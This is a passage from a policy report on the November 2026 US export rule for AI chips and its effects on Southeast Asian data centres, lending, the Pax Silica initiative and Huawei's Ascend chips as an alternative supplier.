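Malaysia's permit covers only AI chips leaving the country. Importing them requires no licence, so officials have no count of arrivals to compare with the servers in a data centre. A smuggler can avoid the permit by declaring the servers as something else, and customs may never learn that any are missing.

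### The trade agreement of October 2025

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under the agreement, the United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and exempted some products.

In the clauses on economic security, Malaysia agreed to work with the United States on controlling trade in sensitive technology, align with unilateral US export controls, and ensure that its companies did not undermine them. Singapore, by contrast, has refused to enforce those controls.

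Opposition politicians said the government had signed away its freedom to set its own policy, and ministers replied that Malaysia would act under its own laws. A month later, China's commerce ministry said it had serious concerns about parts of the agreement. The clauses fit poorly with Malaysia's policy of hedging between the two powers, and with an industry that may get half its business from Chinese customers.

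It is doubtful how far the clauses bind Malaysia. The agreement needed further steps in both countries before it could take effect, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. BIS's rules do not depend on the agreement, because they apply to the chips whether or not the host government has agreed to them.

### The reply to the November 2026 rule

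The Malaysian government changed its position several times in November 2026. On 10 November, two days after the news about Nvidia's chief executive broke, Johari said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, was not under investigation, because nobody had produced credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request.

On 12 November he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was probably right about the law, because the 2025 permit does not cover chips that stay in the country, and Malaysia had no rule against renting them to Chinese companies.

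A day later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia and, if so, whether legally. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said the same day that Malaysia had still received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that accusers should supply the shipping manifests. The government seems to have changed its mind because of American attention, since it reported no new evidence of its own.

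BIS issued its rule on 16 November. Johari told data-centre operators to comply, saying that the chips were strategic assets and that the rules would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia also asked the US embassy and trade representatives to clarify the rules on licensing and on data-centre services for third parties.

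Johari planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The operators could not safely wait for that notice, because the rule took effect the next day and applies to them directly.

On 24 November, after BIS had moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six other companies, the ministry said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise all operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry did not order operators to refuse them. The American blacklist is not by itself binding under Malaysian law, but an operator that ignores it may lose access to American chips.

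The ministry also corrected the list, in which BIS had placed three of the seven companies in Malaysia. One of them, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary and, according to Malaysian records, does not run or rent space in any data centre in Malaysia.

### A law on data centres

Johari announced on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processors they plan to import. He wanted to ensure that restricted chips were imported for use in the country and not for re-export.

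This would fill the gap left by the permit, because officials would have a figure to check against the racks. If the law covered only new applicants, parliament would have to extend it to reach the 55 centres already running.

The list of disclosures leaves out customers. BIS's limit on remote access depends on who rents the computing power and who owns the renter, yet an operator could report every chip correctly while renting all of them to a Beijing company. A law that also recorded large tenants would help Malaysian operators comply and help the government answer Washington's questions about who uses the chips. It would also require Malaysia to collect information about Chinese companies that Washington would like to have, which a government trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and China may prefer to avoid.

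BIS has given Malaysia a reason to act quickly. It says it may blacklist foreign companies and people involved in evasion or temporarily bar them from receiving American goods, and it may also take measures against countries that "tolerate evasion".

### A Johor data centre with two tenants

For example, a Malaysian company owns and runs a data centre in Johor. An American cloud company leases one hall and has installed 5,000 of its own GB300s there. In the other hall, the Malaysian company keeps 1,000 GB300s that it bought in 2025 and rents over a network to a Beijing company.

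The American tenant's chips did not need a licence when they arrived. Any further orders are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia because the tenant is headquartered in the United States, but the seller has to file reports.

The Beijing company's 1,000 chips have a combined score of:

1,000 × 60,000 = 60 million TPP

This is five times the limit of 12 million. The Malaysian company was already providing the service when BIS published the rule, so it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. The chips have not moved. If the company cut the customer back to 150 chips, or 9 million TPP, it could continue without a licence, as long as the building is not linked to another site serving the same customer.

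The table shows what else each party might want to do.

| Transaction | US licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian company buys 100 GB300s for Malaysian customers | Yes, case by case | Malaysia is one of the five named countries |
| The Malaysian company buys 2,000 GB300s to rent to the American tenant | Probably yes | The chips go to a Malaysian company |
| The Beijing company buys its own GB300s for the hall | Yes, presumption of denial | Its parent is in China, a requirement since 2023 |
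| The Beijing company uses the 1,000 rented chips only to recommend videos | No, with reports | The exception for commercial recommender systems |
| The Malaysian company moves 500 GB300s to its site in Thailand | Yes, case by case | Thailand is a named country; Malaysia also requires its own permit |

Future shipments to the American tenant might also need a licence because of the Chinese tenant. BIS describes the new control as applying to exports to data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster summarises it similarly. Taken literally, this wording covers every AI chip that goes into such a building, including those in the American tenant's hall.

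BIS may not have intended this, and companies can ask about it in their comments on the rule. Until BIS answers, a careful American tenant will want to know who the other tenants are. A landlord in Johor who has to choose between tenants will probably keep the American one, because its chips are easier to replace and its business does not depend on a licence.

### What lenders have done

Developers borrow most of the money for data centres, so the effects appeared first in bank lending. On 13 November, three days before BIS issued the rule, banking executives told Teoh that lenders had put about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian projects on hold. "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute," one of them said. The bankers expected delays of up to six months, depending on when Washington clarified its policy.

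Lenders have responded to the rule by increasingly asking for proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks have also delayed plans to share loans with other lenders, because some borrowers may not get the licences they need.

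The licensing process could keep smaller developers from buying chips. A licence application needs a purchase order, so a company has to commit to buying the chips before it has a licence, and it may not get the money to pay for them until afterwards. A company with its own cash can cover the gap, but a start-up that planned to borrow nearly everything may not find a supplier willing to wait for payment.

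Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, cites a Bloomberg report that lenders had delayed four loans in the region, worth $7.8 billion together, or were reviewing them further. A report on a Chinese financial news site, CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), gives the details:

- $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investor Bain Capital: lenders are taking longer over their checks
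- $480 million for Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company: banks have asked more questions
- $372 million for Digital Halo, a data-centre company backed by the Swiss investor Partners Group: one bank has dropped out
- $300 million for a data centre in Thailand: a fund has withdrawn.

Bridge accounts for about 85 per cent of the total, so the figure mostly reflects one very large loan rather than the whole market. The total is also only about a sixth of the roughly $48 billion that banks have lent to data centres in Southeast Asia. Reportedly, no lender had cancelled a deal by 29 November. Bankers speaking anonymously in the week of the Nvidia scandal estimated that half of Malaysian deals had stopped, and their estimate covers only new projects, so both figures can be right.

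YTL Power, whose group runs data centres in Johor and is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, between 10 and 13 November as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. According to Tan, The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a YTL centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. The fall came before the rule, and it reflects investors' fear about one tenant more than the cost of licences. DayOne, the largest supplier of data centres to TikTok's parent, ByteDance, has also suspended its plans to list shares in the United States.

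### Forecasts for Malaysia

Samuel Tan, who runs the Malaysian firm Olive Tree Property Consultants, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects to struggle to raise money if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with US rules.

The Shanghai-based manager was gloomier and said that up to half of the data-centre capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, and the signed total was high partly because operators had signed for electricity to fix its price.

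American companies should gain from this because they can bring chips to Johor without a licence. But on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and did not say how the tax would work or when it would start.

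Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that American cloud companies could move at most about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity home, because some customers need a data centre nearby, some countries restrict where data may go, and the United States is short of power. That would put about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity at risk, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The two percentages imply that American cloud companies account for a little over a quarter of Malaysia's planned capacity.

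If that is right, a forecast that American tenants will replace the Chinese ones looks optimistic, because the Americans would have to roughly double or triple their plans in Malaysia while the US president was threatening to tax them for going there. Kenanga expects to know more in 2027. The BIS rule is in force and the tax is only a threat, but a company choosing a site for a building that will last twenty years has to consider both.

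### Thailand

Thailand has attracted the same mix of American and Chinese companies on a smaller scale. Amazon opened a cloud region in Bangkok in January 2025. Google announced a $1 billion investment in 2024, and TikTok said in early 2025 that it would spend $8.8 billion in the country over five years.

Under the November rule, TikTok can rent any number of chips to choose videos for its users, because there is an exception for recommender systems. But as a Chinese-owned company it needs a licence to buy them, and BIS would presumptively refuse one, so it has to rent. A Thai operator needs a licence for every new order of chips it adds for TikTok, while an American operator does not.

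One US criminal case bears on BIS's claim of diversion risk. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said that 400 of the older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that investigators stopped two later shipments of newer models. The case involves few chips and few people, but it is evidence that smugglers used both routes.

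BIS had already put Thailand on the list when it also blacklisted Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. It has not said what the subsidiary did.

### Indonesia

Indonesia's plans also involve American companies. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services there, while Nvidia and the telecoms company Indosat announced a $200 million AI centre in the city of Surakarta. Developers have also built data centres on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore, for much the same reasons as in Johor.

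The best-known Indonesian case involved remote access, not smuggling. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought 32 server racks, containing about 2,300 Nvidia GB200 chips, for about $100 million, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use them from China. Because the chips would stay in Jakarta, the arrangement broke no published rule.

That is exactly the kind of arrangement that BIS has now restricted. The GB200 belongs to the same generation as the B200, and at the B200's score of about 36,000 TPP the order comes to:

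2,300 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million TPP

If INF Tech is still using all of it, Indosat is about seven times over the limit and needs a licence by 17 February 2027. Indosat would also need a licence to buy another rack for an Indonesian university.

Thailand and Indonesia both promised in joint trade statements in 2025 to cooperate with Washington on export controls. BIS still put both on its list, along with Malaysia, which had made a stronger promise. Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments also covers Thailand and Indonesia.

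### Vietnam

Buyers in Vietnam have needed a licence for AI chips for longer, since late 2023, because the country is in Country Group D:1. A Vietnamese company is now in much the same position as a Malaysian one, but an American company is worse off in Vietnam than in Malaysia because BIS does not exempt American buyers there.

Despite the requirement, the Vietnamese technology company FPT announced a $200 million AI centre using Nvidia's chips in 2024. Vietnam's leader, To Lam, asked President Trump in July 2025 to lift the American restrictions on high-technology exports. In August 2026 Vietnam was still in group D.

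## American and Chinese offers to these states

Vietnam asked Washington to lift its restrictions, and many other buyers want the same. Since July 2025 the United States has instead offered its partners help with buying complete American AI systems, and membership of Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and minerals. Neither offer removes a licence requirement. China has far fewer chips to sell, but it also offers cloud services and AI models that anyone can download.

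### The American exports programme

President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A "stack" is everything a customer needs to run an AI service: chips and servers, data tools, models, cybersecurity, and applications for a particular sector such as health. The programme is now called American SI Exports, after the new official term "Super Intelligence".

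The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* opened the programme's first round to standing teams of companies that together could supply a full stack. A team did not have to name a buyer. Commerce adds the teams it selects to a menu of vetted packages, which American officials then present to governments and companies abroad, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

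The U.S. Department of Commerce accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In mid-November the department chose 33 teams. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and that several lead more than one.

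A second route opened on 30 November for teams formed around a particular deal abroad. These teams need to supply only the parts the buyer wants, which suits small states better. Suppose the Estonian tax authority wants an AI assistant for its staff and already has computing time elsewhere. Under the first route, American officials would offer it a package that includes chips, but under the second, an American team could propose just the model, security and application.

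According to Pillsbury (2026), a selected package may receive priority when the US government lobbies for American exporters, priority in export licence reviews, and referrals for federal finance. The value of priority in licence reviews depends on where the buyer is.

| Buyer of 500 GB300s | Licence needed | What priority review adds |
|---|---|---|
| A Danish hospital group | No | Nothing |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia | No | Nothing |
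| A Malaysian telecoms company | Yes | Possibly a shorter wait |
| A Saudi ministry | Yes | Possibly a shorter wait |

BIS can still refuse to license the Malaysian and Saudi orders, since the executive order requires exporters to comply with all the usual controls. Financing may matter more to the buyers. Banks have begun to ask Southeast Asian developers for proof of a licence before they lend, and a federal loan or guarantee could help a buyer while it waits for one.

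The department chose the teams only in mid-November, and selection is not a contract, as IANS points out, so no large sale can yet be credited to the programme. The biggest American deals in the Gulf, for Stargate UAE and Humain, came from separate talks between governments and companies. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

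The list of team leaders partly supports their worry. Microsoft was renting chips in Norway and Portugal long before it had a government label. The programme would make more difference in countries that large cloud companies tend to skip, such as Malta or Iceland, but teams can be selected without working there.

A state that buys a full package also gives up some of the control that "sovereign" computing is meant to provide. Denmark bought American chips for Gefion but chose its own operator and can run any model on it. A buyer of the full package would also depend on American companies for the model and the security software.

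### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The State Department launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration that day: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The initiative is meant to reduce reliance on Chinese minerals and manufacturing, though the declaration does not name China.

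*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is not binding and consists mainly of shared beliefs and intentions. Members intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, to act against dumping and overcapacity, and to build trusted networks and data centres. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to everything from minerals to AI models. The text does not mention export licences, and a promise to endeavour leaves BIS free to refuse any sale.

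Members also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. That wording lets Singapore sign without giving up its position that it does not enforce American export controls.

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, know-how and manufacturing equipment, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, one of them on "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security.

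No EU country signed the declaration, which fits the objections European governments raised that month. Beijing objected for other reasons. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

Little money has followed so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that a search for records did not show how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. The fund is not meant for data centres, but at Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, $250 million would pay for about 2,200 GB300s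 and their buildings.

A smaller project may be more relevant to chip smuggling. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama and might spread to other countries, with an award of up to $50 million. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and speed up cargo that passes. Singapore's police have had to ask other governments what became of servers that left the country, and a shared system could provide some of that information. It could also favour large shippers, because the State Department has not settled how a company left out of the trusted group could appeal. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed an award by 17 November.

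Membership in Pax Silica can involve harder bargaining than the declaration suggests. The Philippines joined in April 2026 and offered a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. Joshua Bingcang, who runs the agency responsible for the land, said in May that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups opposed the project because it would take agricultural land.

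### Who has joined, and who still needs a licence

By August 2026, 25 countries had signed the December Pax Silica declaration and 35 had signed a looser statement on access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission also signed the declaration for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The table lists membership and licence rules for the states in this report, plus the Philippines.

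| State | Pax Silica | Licence for an H100 since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Yes, unless the buyer is American |
| Qatar | Signed January 2026 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed January 2026 | Not for approved buyers |
| Sweden, Finland, Norway | Signed March to May 2026 | No |
| Philippines | Signed April 2026 | No |
| Greece, Portugal | Signed June 2026 | No |
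| Denmark, Poland, Malta, Baltic states | Through the EU only; Estonia is also an observer | No |
| Iceland | Not a member | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Not members | Yes |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Not members | Yes, unless the buyer is American |
| Vietnam | Not a member | Yes |

The other signatories are Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Netherlands takes part but has not signed.

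Membership has little to do with licensing. Buyers in Iceland need no licence, although the country has not joined. Qatar joined in January but is still in Country Group D:4, as is Saudi Arabia, which has not joined. The Nordic members had free access before they signed. The UAE is the only member whose access clearly improved after it joined, and BIS attributed that change to military cooperation and investment.

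Singapore is the clearest test, because it joined on the first day and was then the only member from Southeast Asia (Ang 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). It signed again in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, the same day BIS announced the rule that named Singapore among the five countries. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which had signed neither declaration, got the same terms.

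Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly put off the BIS decision several times, and a defender of Pax Silica could argue that Singapore's membership may have contributed to the delay. But he could have had other reasons, such as the number of American companies in Singapore, and the State Department, which runs Pax Silica, does not decide on licences.

Membership may still help Singapore in its talks with Washington. Singapore's request for "trusted access" is close to the wording that the United States signed in December 2025. If the working group on safe harbours produced a standard that BIS accepted, Singaporean operators that met it might avoid separate reviews. As of early December, BIS had not agreed to accept such a standard.

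Singapore belongs to both the American group and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Kazakhstan is also a member of the Chinese-proposed organization.

### Huawei's offers

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 910C, its leading model in 2025, has an advertised peak of about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of:

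800 × 16 = 12,800

That is about four-fifths of an H100 and a fifth of a GB300. The 910C joins two of the older 910B processors in one package. Huawei makes up for the slower chips by linking more of them, 384 in its CloudMatrix system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system needed about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's comparable rack. That is a serious drawback in Singapore, where electricity is expensive, but less of one in the Gulf.

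The known offers to the states in this report were small.

| Date | Place | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026, through the local company Skyvast | Government withdrew the announcement |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Low thousands of the older 910B, and remote access to CloudMatrix | No sale completed when Bloomberg reported it |

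On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS published its guidance on Ascend chips, **Malaysia's** deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to run Ascend processors on a national scale, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry then said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

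The reversal concerned a fairly small machine. If all the processors had been 910Cs, they would have had:

3,000 × 12,800 = 38.4 million TPP

That equals about 2,400 H100s or 640 GB300s. It would have been about 50% larger than Gefion was when it opened, or smaller than Gefion if it used 910Bs. Malaysia stood to lose much more from a quarrel with Washington, since its data-centre industry depends on Nvidia.

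Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached possible customers in the Gulf and Thailand, but that the UAE had shown no interest. Huawei offered remote access to CloudMatrix rather than the machines because it had too few 910C chips to export. An operator that accepts gets computing power without Nvidia, but it has no machines in its own country and its data passes to a Chinese company.

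China offers Huawei's chips, and customers abroad can also rent AI chips in Chinese companies' cloud regions.

### The American guidance on Ascend chips

BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025 names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. BIS reasons that Huawei probably had them designed with American software or made with American equipment, without the required licence. US law forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service goods they know were made in breach of US export rules. BIS says that a company dealing in these chips without permission risks criminal and civil penalties.

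The department first said in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, then soon replaced that statement with a warning about the risks. The legal position in the guidance changed less than the press release, but the softer wording gave foreign buyers slightly more room to argue that they could use the chips.

China's commerce ministry called the guidance bullying, and on 21 May it warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian company with customers in both countries therefore faced threats from both governments. The American threat is more serious for most operators because BIS can cut off their supply of Nvidia chips. An operator that installs 500 Ascends beside 5,000 GB300s puts its much larger investment in Nvidia chips at risk.

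Public bodies are somewhat safer because the United States is unlikely to prosecute a foreign ministry, but a ministry still needs private companies to build and maintain its machine.

### How many chips Huawei can spare

Estimates of Huawei's output have differed widely.

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Projection cited by CSIS | 1.8 million leading chips by the end of 2025 |
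| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | At most 200,000 in 2025, most or all for Chinese companies |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | About 600,000 of the 910C in 2026; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend models |

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two. Kessler gave his figure to Congress, where he also warned that China was investing heavily and catching up. He had a reason to choose a low number, because it supported his department's view that the controls were working. Huawei had the opposite incentive, so its plans could be too high, and American controls on high-bandwidth memory made them harder to meet.

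Even the top of Huawei's planned range is modest by the standards of the American offers. At 6,400 TPP for each die, 1.6 million dies come to:

1,600,000 × 6,400 ≈ 10.2 billion TPP ≈ 650,000 H100s

The UAE's reported agreement with Washington allows it to import about three times as much every year. If Huawei exported a tenth of its planned 2026 output, buyers worldwide would share the equivalent of about 65,000 H100s, half of what the Commerce Department authorised for Humain alone.

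In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It attributes the gap to the number and efficiency of the chips, since China has plenty of energy. Huawei has little reason to send chips to Riyadh while its own largest sites are this far behind.

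BIS now reviews sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies case by case. Each H200 that a Chinese company receives might free an Ascend for export, but only if a Chinese buyer would otherwise have bought that Ascend.

### Whether restrictions drive buyers to China

Brookings predicted in January 2025 that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia has made the same argument against almost every control. BIS never enforced the quotas, so they did not test the prediction. The Gulf states come closer to a test because their buyers have needed licences since late 2023.

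After three years of licences, G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and Humain had placed its orders with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Singapore and Malaysia responded to the November 2026 rule by asking Washington for access and clarification. The evidence on chips so far is mostly against the prediction.

The Gulf companies' loyalty might not survive tighter US restrictions. They were waiting for permission that they had good reason to expect, and they eventually got it. A buyer that BIS refused several times would have much less to lose by trying Huawei. The supply of Chinese chips was also very small throughout these years, so the companies gave up little by staying loyal. The argument that China has no chips to spare applies to 2025 and 2026, and it will weaken if Huawei meets its plans.

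If BIS refuses licences for large rentals, Malaysia's Chinese tenants could in theory bring their own Huawei Ascend chips to Johor. That would make little sense now, because Chinese companies rent abroad largely to escape the chip shortage at home, and the landlord would risk American penalties. If Ascends became plentiful, only the landlord's risk would remain as an obstacle.

China already competes strongly in AI models, where a shortage of chips matters much less because anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it. Humain commissioned its Arabic model from China's MiniMax. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects ran in countries on good terms with Washington, and neither needed Chinese chips.

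CSIS had expected this kind of drift, and the American exports programme is partly a response to it, since its packages include models. But these paid packages have to compete with models that are free to download, and export controls on chips don't change that.

### Pooling among middle powers

Some politicians want smaller countries to work together instead of choosing between the two powers. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft.

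Pooling could mean buying chips together, sharing a machine, or bargaining as a group. Joint buying can get a better price and earlier delivery from Nvidia, which has most of the market and can ignore an order for 1,000 chips. Sharing a machine spreads its fixed costs and keeps it in use, though under either arrangement the chips still come from the same makers.

EuroHPC is the main arrangement already operating for sharing and jointly funding supercomputers. Ten countries share LUMI, and six are helping to pay for LUMI-AI. The joint gigafactory that Poland and the Baltic states want was still a proposal in July 2026. Private companies would place most of the orders under the EU's pledge to buy American chips, so the pledge is not a joint purchase.

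A shared machine could also help states that now need licences. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access only for companies from embargoed countries and Macau. A Malaysian university needs a licence to install 100 GB300s in Kuala Lumpur, but it could use any number of chips in Finland over a network. If Malaysia or Singapore paid for a share of a European or Japanese machine, its researchers could use that machine without applying to BIS.

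Governments have reasons to hesitate. They would be spending public money on a building abroad, while the host country would get the jobs and the use of the waste heat. Sensitive data would leave their own country, and the host might put its own users first in a shortage. Most commercial operators in Johor would gain nothing, because their business is owning the machines.

Bargaining as a group depends on having something Washington needs. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply equipment or memory that makers of advanced chips depend on, and Japan and South Korea have brought that leverage into the US-led Pax Silica. The Netherlands has kept some distance by not signing, and in November five other EU countries backed it against the MATCH Act. Iceland, Malta and Malaysia have no comparable product to withhold, so a purchasing group of only such buyers would get better prices more easily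 than better export rules.
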